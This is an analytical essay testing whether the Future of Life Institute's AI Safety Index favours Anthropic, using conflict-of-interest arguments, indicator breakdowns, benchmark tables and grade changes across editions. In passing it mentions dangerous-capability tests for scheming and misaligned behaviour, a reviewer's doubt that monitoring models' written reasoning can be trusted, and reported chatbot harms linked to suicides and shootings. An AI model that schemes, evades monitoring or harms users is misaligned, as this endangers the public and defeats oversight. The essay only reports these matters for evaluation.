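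Bak-Coleman's example is Page Hedley, the head of the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley has worked for OpenAI, for a Georgetown University research center with effective altruist funding, and for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman does not accuse him of wrongdoing. He argues that an organization's independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would believe in it, so the organization cannot simply declare itself independent. He takes this standard from METR's own policy, under which the test is whether full publication of a conflict would give such a person "materially less trust in the assessment." He then asks how the public would see evaluators of oil companies if the evaluators' funding came from charities set up by oil investors.

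Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some investors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. This reply deserves more attention than he gives it. Once Moskovitz has donated his shares, he no longer profits if METR evaluates Anthropic favorably. But the foundation's budget still depends on the value of Anthropic's shares, so the organizations it funds still have an interest in the company's success.

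A rough calculation shows how strong that remaining interest is. Suppose a funder supplies a share *s* of a rater's budget and holds a share *h* of its own assets in one developer, and a damaging report would cut the developer's value by a fraction *d*. If the funder reduces its grants in proportion to its losses, the rater loses about *s × h × d* of its income. With *s* at one half, *h* at 43% and *d* at 10%, all values that favor the critics' argument, the loss is about 2%. An organization would notice a loss of that size but would be very unlikely to abandon its mission because of it.

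The rater would lose far more, *s* or half its income, if the funder took offense and withdrew altogether. Donating the shares makes this less likely because the funder no longer has personal wealth at stake, but the people who run the foundation could still have pride, friendships and budgets to protect. Selling the shares and diversifying would remove almost all of the foundation's financial interest. Barring anyone with a stake or a relative in the company from grant decisions would reduce some of the remaining conflicts of interest.

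The reply is therefore a fairly good answer to the accusation that raters are protecting a stock price, but a poor one to Bak-Coleman's complaint about legitimacy. Many reasonable people would trust the FLI Index less after learning that an FLI director was an early investor in the company that always ranks first. FLI could easily reduce the problem by disclosing the size of Tallinn's holding and excluding him from decisions about the Index, if it does not already do so.

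But outsiders' loss of trust doesn't show that a grade is wrong. They can have good reason to distrust grades that are all correct, and may trust a badly wrong one because they haven't heard of the conflict. Someone applying Bak-Coleman's standard to FLI would also have to distrust its grades for both Anthropic and xAI, without knowing whether either was too high or too low.

### Motive, opportunity and an altered grade

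Tallinn's shares in Anthropic give him a motive to favor the company, and his seat on FLI's board gives him some opportunity, but there is no evidence that Anthropic's grade would have been lower under another company's name. One crude check is to compare Anthropic's valuation with its lead over OpenAI in the Index. The valuation rose about sixteenfold between February 2025 and May 2026, giving anyone with a fixed stake far more reason to protect the company. Yet the lead fell from 0.54 points in Summer 2025 to 0.36 that winter, and was 0.38 in Summer 2026.

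If investors' interests were driving the grades, one might have expected the lead to widen, but it did not. This is weak evidence, since favoritism need not grow with the sums involved and the companies' behavior changed over the same months. It does count against the simpler claim that more money reliably leads to higher scores.

Evidence of another shared house or grant would strengthen the case for a motive, but it would not make it any clearer whether such ties affected the grades. Researchers studying bond and ESG ratings have made more progress because they could compare the grades that raters with and without an ownership tie gave the same company. For the FLI Index, the nearest equivalent would be to match each reviewer's individual grades, which FLI keeps confidential, with that reviewer's grants, shareholdings and personal links to the nine companies.

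## What the grading criteria reward

If shared beliefs are the source of the bias, a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic could still give it an advantage by applying criteria that happen to suit it. Axios raised a related caution in its story on the Summer 2026 Index, noting that FLI has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that panelists such as Russell, Krueger and Maharaj share its concerns. How much such criteria could affect the rankings depends on what the 37 indicators measure.

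### Three kinds of indicator

Some indicators record how a company's models behave. Most record what the company has written down, set up or signed, and a few record how it engages with people who worry about extreme risk. The table sorts all 37 indicators into these three categories, based on their definitions in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 report. The categories are not FLI's own, and a few indicators would fit in more than one.

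| Domain | Model behavior | Documents, procedures and conduct | Engagement with the safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Governance and Accountability | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| *Total* | 5 | 28 | 4 |

Model behavior covers four sets of benchmark tests and the record of serious incidents. Engagement covers leaders' statements about extreme risk, support for outside safety research, participation in FLI's survey, and endorsement of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The large middle column includes indicators ranging from bug bounties and watermarks to whistleblowing policies. Two of its indicators, military contracts and the treatment of employees who raise concerns, are more about conduct than paperwork.

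If a reviewer weighted every indicator in a domain equally, documents, procedures and conduct would decide about 82% of the overall score, and model behavior and engagement would decide roughly 9% each. A company with an A on all four engagement indicators would then score 0.37 points higher than an otherwise identical company with an F on all four. That is almost exactly Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but OpenAI's engagement was well above zero, since it answered the survey and funds outside research. A 0.37-point difference would be less than a fifth of Anthropic's lead over xAI.

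A critic could reasonably count two more Existential Safety indicators as engagement, since they also reflect the community's priorities. One covers a company's strategy for controlling future systems, and the other covers its published safety research. The research that FLI counts includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Moving both indicators into the engagement column raises its share to about 18% and the largest possible effect to 0.70 points. That is about half of Anthropic's lead over Meta, so under this broader definition shared beliefs could substantially affect rankings in the middle of the table.

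The remaining indicators mostly reward companies for publishing information, and Anthropic publishes more than its rivals. It is the only one of the nine to release both its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and a specification of how its models should behave. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, which people with no interest in catastrophic risk might well want companies to do too.

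Safety frameworks are a harder case because Anthropic has published one since 2023, and a company that helps establish a type of document has an advantage when raters begin to grade it. But governments now ask for much the same material. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, which present the evidence to reviewers, list the indicators alongside the EU's code of practice and laws from California, New York and Illinois. The EU code requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The three state laws call on large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Officials with no ties to Anthropic would therefore ask many of the same questions as the institute.

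Existential Safety has less support of this kind, because leading governance frameworks, as FLI concedes, do not explicitly address a company's strategy for existential risk. FLI included the subject because prominent researchers consider such planning urgent, so the belief account is most plausible here. Anthropic earned its lowest grade, a D+, in this domain.

Some demanding indicators cannot have favored any company much because none met them. The sheets record no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies. No company ran a human uplift trial on the model that FLI assessed. Such trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without AI. A generous reviewer might have given Anthropic or Google DeepMind some credit for trials involving earlier models.

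### Credit for engaging with the safety community

Reviewers give one grade per domain, so nobody outside the panel can tell how many points a company gained from a single indicator. The reviewers' comments and the pattern of grades still give some evidence of how much each of the four engagement indicators mattered.

The indicator on leaders' statements asks whether they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and warn others about them. This rewards companies for what their leaders say, but the reviewers were skeptical when companies' conduct didn't match. According to the Future of Life Institute, they saw a gap between the public messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and Google's political conduct, and another between Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047, a proposed California safety law, and the silence of his company, xAI, on most policy questions. In Information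 Sharing, xAI received a D and Mistral, whose leaders the reviewers considered the most dismissive of extreme risk, received a D-. The grades were this close even though xAI had also published some of its system prompts, which suggests that leaders' opinions did not count heavily.

Support for outside safety research probably mattered more. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for existential safety and scored above the other six companies only because of their research records and their help for external researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the rest an F. At face value, those grades add about 0.22 points to the overall scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, and 0.17 to Google DeepMind's. They help separate the top three from the rest but don't put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

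This indicator rewards developers for funding outside research, which can improve safety, but the recipients belong to the same field as many of the reviewers. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Krueger was a founding research director. That link to the panel is weak, and any influence it had would have favored OpenAI. The indicator would be less open to this concern if it credited access to models and data, which any qualified researcher could use, separately from grants.

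Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai received credit for answering FLI's survey. Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the improved response showed that companies "care." Companies may also be responding because they have learned how the grading works. Under equal weights, getting an A rather than an F for answering adds less than 0.07 points to the overall score. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but no other pair of companies ranked next to each other. Answers can also supply evidence for other indicators, some of it unfavorable. Z.ai, for example, confirmed in its reply that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

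The Superintelligence Statement is the hardest of the four to defend. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and FLI both organized it and campaigns for that prohibition, so grading companies on whether they endorse it rewards them for supporting the rater's own campaign. A company could oppose a prohibition for respectable reasons and still take excellent precautions.

The indicator for endorsing the Statement probably doesn't affect the ranking. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states that the companies it assesses aim to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and its summary of the Information Sharing grades credits none of them with an endorsement. If no company has endorsed the Statement, all nine lose the same credit and their order stays the same. If only one had endorsed it, that company would gain less than 0.07 points under equal weights. FLI could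 drop the indicator with almost no effect on the Index, and critics would lose something easy to attack.

Several comments also count against the idea that the panel simply rewards the community's favorite research. One reviewer argued at length that interpretability is inadequate as a company's main safety strategy because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Interpretability is an important part of Anthropic's program, and Dario Amodei has written an essay on its urgency. Another reviewer rejected alignment as a primary strategy. Alignment is the effort to make systems pursue their developers' intended goals. One comment called monitoring models' written reasoning untrustworthy. In Risk Assessment, a panelist complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and overlook deaths that are already happening. The reviewers share a fear of advanced AI but disagree about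 what companies should do.

### What the benchmarks measured

Benchmark scores leave reviewers the least room for interpretation. Stanford University's HELM Safety suite tests how models handle requests involving violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms. AIR-Bench, also run by Stanford, uses 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories and records how often a model appropriately refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other qualities. The Center for AI Safety's six tests include lying under pressure and answering hazardous virology questions. The Future of Life Institute reported these averages:

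| Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | D- |
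| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Chinese companies came first on two of the four benchmarks, Alibaba Cloud on HELM Safety and Z.ai on AIR-Bench, and Anthropic led the other two. Anthropic's widest margin was on the suite from the Center for AI Safety, whose board includes Tallinn, but xAI came third there, ahead of Google DeepMind. Alibaba Cloud's average on that suite omits one test for which it had no result. Meta had no results at all, so its D- is based entirely on the other indicators in the domain.

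The benchmarks alone don't explain the Current Harms grades. Anthropic and OpenAI each beat the other on two benchmarks, yet Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI a C. Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F, although they had identical averages on three of the benchmarks. The reviewers cited reasons outside the benchmarks, including lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots and xAI's mass production of sexualized images. Those reasons may be sound, but they make the grades depend on judgment even in the domain that relies most on measurement.

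The sheets contain two apparent errors in Google DeepMind's figures. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 matches the mean of four of its five results and seems to omit a zero on a test of social bias. With the zero, which may reflect a failed run, the mean would be 0.70. Its AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores listed beneath it, which is impossible for an average. One error raises the company's score and the other lowers it, so carelessness is a better explanation than favoritism.

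### The ranking without the contested domains

Another way to test the criteria is to remove the domains that most reflect the safety community's outlook and see whether the developers' ranking changes. The calculation below drops Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Information Sharing, which together contain all four engagement indicators. It averages the other three domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, and Governance and Accountability.

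The Future of Life Institute publishes exact scores only for the overall result, so the calculation has to use letter grades for the domains. Because each letter marks the bottom of a range, the averages are too low. The error is largest near the bottom of the table, since an F covers everything from zero to just under 0.7. The table therefore also shows the upper limit each company's three-domain average could approach if its true scores were at the top of their ranges.

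| Developer | Published overall score | Three domains, from letters | Upper limit for three domains | Current Harms alone, from letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 1.7 |
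| xAI | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.0 |

Anthropic stays first regardless of rounding, because its lowest possible average, 2.67, is above OpenAI's highest, 2.43. Calculated from letter grades alone, its lead over OpenAI is 0.45 points across all six domains, 0.57 across these three and 0.70 on Current Harms. Rounding may account for some of that increase, but there is no sign that Anthropic ranks first because of the domains that critics have most reason to distrust.

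The lower ranks are less stable. Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, though rounding alone could explain the switch. On Current Harms, both companies overtake Meta by a full letter grade. A scorecard that covered only current harms would still rank Anthropic first, but it would put these two Chinese developers above every American company outside the top three.

Reweighting the six existing domains would not easily move Anthropic out of first place. It leads five of them, and OpenAI leads only Risk Assessment, where both companies received a C+. Any weighting that put OpenAI first would have to rely on its small lead in that domain.

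These calculations test the effect of the choice of domains. They cannot detect leniency within a domain, because they use the same reviewers' grades. A reviewer with a high opinion of Anthropic might raise its grade a little in every domain, which would also produce a lead that survives almost any change of weights. Better conduct in every domain would produce the same pattern. The recalculation does undermine the narrower claim that Anthropic wins because FLI grades companies on existential risk.

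### Mistral's objection and open-weight models

Mistral publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. After finishing last in July 2026, it told Axios that the Index penalizes this approach. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add safety controls that suit their circumstances. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and described open models, which outsiders can examine, as a check on that power.

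FLI's public reply did not address this argument. In the AFP story carried by NDTV, Tegmark said he was disappointed by Mistral's result and noted that the company had not answered the survey despite repeated approaches. FLI comes closer to an answer in its grading sheets, where it explains that someone who has a model's full weights may be able to remove its protections, whereas a company that hosts its own model can keep the core filters in place when customers adapt it.

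Mistral is right about one FLI indicator, which assesses whether companies stop users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new material). DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released the weights of their leading models without tamper-resistant protections, and an open-weight developer probably could not do well on this indicator with current methods. Grading incident response may also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI could report that it can withdraw a faulty model worldwide, but no company can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

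Another indicator favors Mistral. Under User Privacy, the Future of Life Institute counts it as a strength if customers can run a powerful model on their own machines. The Institute therefore treats the same decision as a risk under one indicator and a benefit under the other, which seems fair because the decision has both effects.

The benchmarks test models without the controls that a bank or hospital might add, so they may understate how safe Mistral's technology is when a careful customer uses it. But not every customer is careful, and a developer can release a model's weights without giving it weak defaults. Z.ai also releases its leading model's weights, and it had the best AIR-Bench result, 0.94 against Mistral's 0.40.

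Most of Mistral's failing grades are unrelated to openness. A company can test for dangerous capabilities, hire outside testers, protect whistleblowers and publish a safety framework whether or not it releases weights. A company that does release them arguably has more reason to test beforehand, because it cannot undo the release. Meta's framework covers both open and closed releases, so a safety framework can accommodate open models. Mistral has published no framework, and the sheets record no dangerous-capability tests for its leading model.

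If FLI accepted the objection and raised Mistral's Current Harms grade from an F to a C, the same as Google DeepMind's, Mistral's overall score would rise by at most a third of a point. It would pass DeepSeek and perhaps xAI, but would close only a third of its gap with Meta.

The argument about concentrated power is more fundamental, because it concerns what a safety index should include. FLI asks companies how they would prevent extreme concentrations of power, but only as part of their existential safety strategy. It also lists concentration of power among the real-world harms that its Current Harms domain does not capture. A rater who shared Mistral's view might make openness a separate domain. Anthropic would probably come last in it, since the sheets list open-weight releases by all eight other companies but none by Anthropic.

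Adding a domain for openness could change who comes first. If it counted equally with the other six and Anthropic got an F, worth zero, Anthropic's overall score would fall to 2.28, and OpenAI would overtake it if it got a C+ for openness. Even an A would raise Mistral only to about 0.85, a D-. Anthropic keeps its lead without the domains closest to the safety community's beliefs, but it might lose that lead if openness, which the community tends to regard with suspicion, were also graded. This is the best support for the belief account to be found in the indicators.

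### Chinese companies and state regulation

Many indicators reward voluntary promises and public documents. In China, the state imposes many requirements on developers, and much of the resulting paperwork goes to regulators rather than the public. If reviewers graded only what companies volunteer to the public, they could wrongly conclude that Chinese developers are less careful.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes a briefing on Chinese law in its grading sheets, which it says is meant to help reviewers who know little about the subject and to reduce systematic bias. The briefing begins with five kinds of instrument: national laws, local rules, recommended technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. It describes who enforces each one and what happens to companies that ignore it. Under the national rules, penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can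 suspend a service. The recommended standards carry no penalties of their own, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules, so in practice companies have to follow them.

In the briefing, FLI also cautions reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because regulators expect different things of them. FLI adds that it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. In each domain, a short summary of the relevant Chinese rules comes before the evidence.

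These summaries show that Chinese regulation overlaps with some parts of the Index much more than others. National rules require companies to limit the personal data they collect and to label AI-generated content. All three Chinese developers accordingly received credit for watermarking, while the sheets report none at Mistral. Rules on what models must refuse may also have contributed to Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's strong benchmark results, though the sheets do not establish this. Both companies earned their best grade, a C-, in Current Harms, the domain where binding regulation is most relevant.

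There is little overlap on catastrophic risk. According to the briefing, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses risks from the most advanced AI. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk systems, but its rules do not apply to these three developers, which are based elsewhere. A Shanghai draft standard mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but requires testing only for cyberattacks. For existential safety, reviewers had only policy guidance and speeches by national leaders to consider. The reviewers who gave all three companies an F in Risk Assessment did not overlook an equivalent legal duty to test for catastrophic risks.

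The reviewers may have given too little credit for a related duty. The general briefing lists pre-deployment security assessments among the national requirements, but the Risk Assessment summary describes national rules as not applicable, presumably because those assessments do not address the dangers FLI has in mind. A Chinese company could therefore pass a compulsory government review and get no credit for it under Risk Assessment. This follows from the definition of risk, so a better-informed reviewer would reach the same result.

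The reviewers did take regulation into account elsewhere. In its recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, FLI says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. It also urges them to move beyond deference to the state, which amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential risk. So the panel gave some credit for obeying the law but also wanted companies to act on their own initiative. Someone who thinks public officials should set the limits on AI might find that preference odd, especially from a panel that also criticizes American companies for regulating themselves badly.

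The Safety Frameworks grades provide a small check for prejudice. Mistral and the three Chinese developers have all signed general commitments but have no framework of their own. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, citing their dedicated safety teams, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The Chinese companies therefore did at least as well as Mistral, a European company in a similar position.

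The briefing addresses the objection that reviewers might misjudge Chinese companies through ignorance, but not the objection to the criteria themselves, since FLI kept the same indicators and let reviewers decide how much weight to give the legal context. That context could have only a limited effect on the ranking. If Z.ai received a C in Risk Assessment for its compulsory security reviews, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to at most 1.21, still below Meta's 1.32. Z.ai would need to gain more than a full letter grade in every domain to catch Google DeepMind.

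FLI could also add an indicator for tests that a company must pass before a regulator allows a release. But companies often submit these results in confidence, so reviewers would have to decide how much to trust the regulator's judgment of evidence they could not see.

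## Whether the grades match what developers did

Comparing the grades with public facts may reveal leniency that reweighting the domains would miss. If reviewers favored Anthropic, its grades should be higher than its record warrants, or stay the same when its record gets worse.

### Four facts about five companies

The table compares five developers on four facts from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grading sheets and summary, then gives their grades in the three domains where those facts matter most. The sheets divide tests for dangerous capabilities into five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and other misaligned behavior, and manipulation of people. The tests in the table are those each company reported for its flagship model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Meta's Muse Spark.

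| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, updated April 2026 | Yes, updated April 2025 | Yes, updated April 2026 | Yes, updated August 2025 | No |
| Reported dangerous-capability tests | All five areas | Four; none on manipulation | Four; none on manipulation | Four; none on automated AI research | None |
| Outside testing before release | One organization named | Five named | Eight named, some as advisers | None reported | None reported |
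| Published whistleblowing policy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Risk Assessment* | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F |
| *Safety Frameworks* | B- | C+ | C- | D | F |
| *Governance and Accountability* | B | C | D+ | F | F |

If each item is counted as a yes or no, Anthropic and OpenAI have all four, Meta has three, xAI has two and DeepSeek has none. The companies' overall scores follow the same order, except that the count doesn't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. Prejudice isn't needed to explain DeepSeek's failing grades in all three domains, because the reviewers had almost nothing to grade.

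The size of the gaps matches the count much less closely. Meta has one item fewer than OpenAI but scored 0.96 points lower overall. xAI has two more than DeepSeek but scored only 0.18 points higher, partly because it received an F in Current Harms while DeepSeek received a D-. Most of the difference in scores between companies with the same documents and procedures therefore comes from reviewers' opinions of the quality of those documents and procedures, or from other evidence.

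The grades fit the facts least well in Risk Assessment. OpenAI's grade was a full letter above Meta's, although both companies reported tests in four areas and left out manipulation. Meta named more outside testers than OpenAI, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which had also tested OpenAI's model. Meta also finished outside testing before employees used the model widely, while OpenAI finished it afterward. Yet two reviewers singled out OpenAI for its broad coverage, and the Future of Life Institute's summary lists the missing manipulation tests as a fault only for Meta.

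Some of this gap is defensible. OpenAI stated which testers had no financial ties to it, and Meta did not. Meta has backed one of its testers, Scale AI, and several others helped to plan or interpret evaluations. OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method of bypassing all its biological safeguards. The sheets describe Meta's bug bounty as covering only privacy and security flaws, although the summary credits Meta with bounties for catastrophic risks. A reviewer could reasonably prefer OpenAI's record on this evidence, but whether the difference justifies a full letter grade is a matter of judgment.

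Anthropic's outside testing was thinner than OpenAI's or Meta's. The only organization named for Opus 4.7 is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested its cyber abilities and checked it for signs of misalignment, and reviewers complained of a "minimal external footprint." Anthropic's C+ must rest mainly on its own tests, which covered all five areas. One reviewer praised those on autonomous research and scheming. The C+ could be generous, but lowering it to Meta's D+ would still leave Anthropic ahead of OpenAI overall.

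The spread in Safety Frameworks grades, from Anthropic's B- to xAI's D, depends on what the four published frameworks contain. Reviewers have repeatedly asked companies for numerical thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to replace its qualitative ones. xAI already has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, so on this point it did more of what reviewers wanted than Anthropic did, despite its lower grade.

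But xAI's framework does not name anyone with authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, or tie the thresholds to particular safeguards, so reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding." Anthropic's policy assigns responsibility to a named office and provides for outside review of its risk reports. Anyone can check these differences by reading the two documents. People may disagree about how much they should count against a missing number, but a threshold seems unlikely to restrain a company if nobody has to act on it.

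In Governance and Accountability, a whistleblowing policy helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI outscored the other three companies, but not why Anthropic scored a full letter grade higher than OpenAI. For that difference, reviewers relied on how the companies treated staff. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had not lived up to their policies, citing the alleged firing of an OpenAI employee, Ryan Beiermeister, and Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. They named no comparable case at Anthropic. That may reflect better treatment of employees, but reviewers can only count disputes that have become public.

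### Anthropic's weaker pause commitment

A single edition of a scorecard cannot show whether grades respond to events. Anthropic provided a good test in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously promised to pause development on its own if its models approached certain limits. In the new version, it committed only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

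One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Anthropic's overall score nevertheless fell by only 0.01 points between the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 scorecards, although several of its domain grades changed.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | D → D- | D → F |
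| Current Harms | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C | D+ → D- | F → F | D+ → D- |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | D+ → C- | D+ → D | F → F |
| Existential Safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and Accountability | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- | D → D+ | D → F | D → F |
| Information Sharing | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- | D- → D+ | C → D | C- → D- |
| *Change in overall score* | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | +0.22 | −0.52 | −0.55 |

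Anthropic's grades fell in two domains and rose in four. The four included Safety Frameworks, which covers the pause commitment, and Current Harms, where reviewers had criticized the company's military work. If reviewers had instead lowered both grades to a D+, Anthropic would have scored about 2.19 and lost first place to OpenAI. One interpretation is that reviewers were lenient, criticizing Anthropic in their comments without lowering its grades in those domains.

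The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic improved in other ways. In March 2026 it updated a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident and adds harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Under version 3 of its main policy, Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months.

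The rise in Anthropic's Governance grade from a B- to a B has a simpler explanation. The Future of Life Institute noted in Winter 2025 that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by Summer 2026 Anthropic had published it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. This helps to explain why Anthropic kept its lead, but it should not have protected Anthropic's score, because reviewers are supposed to grade each company against an absolute standard, regardless of whether other companies broke their promises too.

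The other companies' grades in the domain don't follow a single pattern. OpenAI's framework had not changed since April 2025, well before the winter edition, and its grade stayed at C+. Meta's grade rose after it published a fuller framework. Google DeepMind is the most revealing comparison with Anthropic, because both companies covered more risks but weakened their promise to pause. Google DeepMind's grade fell from a C+ to a C, while Anthropic's rose from a C+ to a B-.

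The reviewers did give reasons for grading Anthropic and Google DeepMind differently. They faulted Google DeepMind for not making clear who could stop a release and for having no audit of its framework, both of which Anthropic's policy addressed. The rise in Anthropic's grade could also reflect a tiny change, since moving from a domain average of 2.69 to 2.70 would change the letter. Even so, this increase is the best evidence of leniency in the two editions. If Anthropic deserved the same C as Google DeepMind, the leniency raised its overall score by about 0.12 points, or roughly a third of its lead over OpenAI.

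The Index's structure also limits how much a retreat from any single commitment can lower a company's grade. The pause commitment is only part of the evidence under four indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, a fall from an A to an F on one of them would lower a company's overall score by 0.17 points. An impartial panel could therefore consider the policy change a serious betrayal and still barely move the total. It is reasonable to object to how FLI adds up its grades, but the objection applies to every company.

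In its earlier ratings, SaferAI gave Anthropic a lower score in July 2025 than in October 2024, which is a partial counterexample to the idea that raters close to Anthropic will not mark it down. The rating was based solely on safety frameworks, so good governance or benchmark results could not make up the loss. Google DeepMind's score also fell, so SaferAI did not single Anthropic out for punishment or protection.

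SaferAI's downgrade of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that sympathy with Anthropic's outlook always keeps a rater from reacting to bad news. It doesn't rule out a smaller advantage, because Anthropic still came first. It also isn't direct evidence about whether FLI's reviewers would do the same, since they do their own scoring.

### Military work and Current Harms

Anthropic's Current Harms grade rose in the first edition that counted military use. On July 14, 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four deals were nearly identical, but the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

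They did so because *The Washington Post* had suggested that Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System used by the US military, may have been involved in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, that was hit on February 28, 2026. According to the grading sheets, 175 to 180 people died, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied any involvement, and Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. The US military was still investigating when FLI finished collecting evidence.

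The sheets also contain evidence in Anthropic's favor. Two days before the strike, Amodei refused a Pentagon demand for a contract permitting any lawful use of Claude. He insisted that the contract ban mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products. Mistral's chief executive, by contrast, said that customers' choices about deployment were not his company's business. A reviewer could condemn Anthropic's part in the war and still consider its limits stronger than its competitors'.

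Military use is one of nine indicators in the domain, so if they are weighted equally, a fall from an A to an F on it would lower a developer's overall score by only 0.07 points. People who regard a possible role in the deaths of schoolchildren as disqualifying will find that absurd. They object to averaging such an event with watermarks and privacy settings, so replacing the reviewers would not resolve their objection.

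Companies other than Anthropic also gained in this domain. OpenAI rose from a C- to a C, Z.ai from a D to a C-, and Alibaba Cloud from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's rise is especially odd if one expects grades to track harm. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of the winter edition, Cumming (2025) attributed that edition's low Current Harms scores largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. By the summer, the sheets also listed shootings in Canada and Florida whose perpetrators allegedly discussed their plans with the chatbot.

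FLI had added two indicators and newer models since the winter, and either change could have raised several companies' grades. Anthropic's grade rose along with those of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, so whatever the cause, its rise is weak evidence that reviewers were protecting Anthropic in particular.

### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Meta's and xAI's conduct, disclosure and participation in FLI's survey all changed in roughly the same six months, so it is difficult to say why their grades changed.

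Meta did change some of its conduct. It ran more tests on Muse Spark and brought in more outside organizations. It also did not release the model's weights, although it had released those of its earlier Llama models without protection against tampering. The Future of Life Institute had urged Meta in the winter to be more cautious about releasing weights, test more rigorously and answer the survey, and by the summer Meta had followed several of these recommendations.

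Other changes involved disclosure. In April 2026, Meta published a new framework and a safety report on Muse Spark with more than 50 pages on dangerous capabilities, compared with about three in xAI's equivalent account of Grok 4.1. Reviewers had far more to examine at Meta, though a longer report isn't necessarily a better one. Meta's grades rose in both Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

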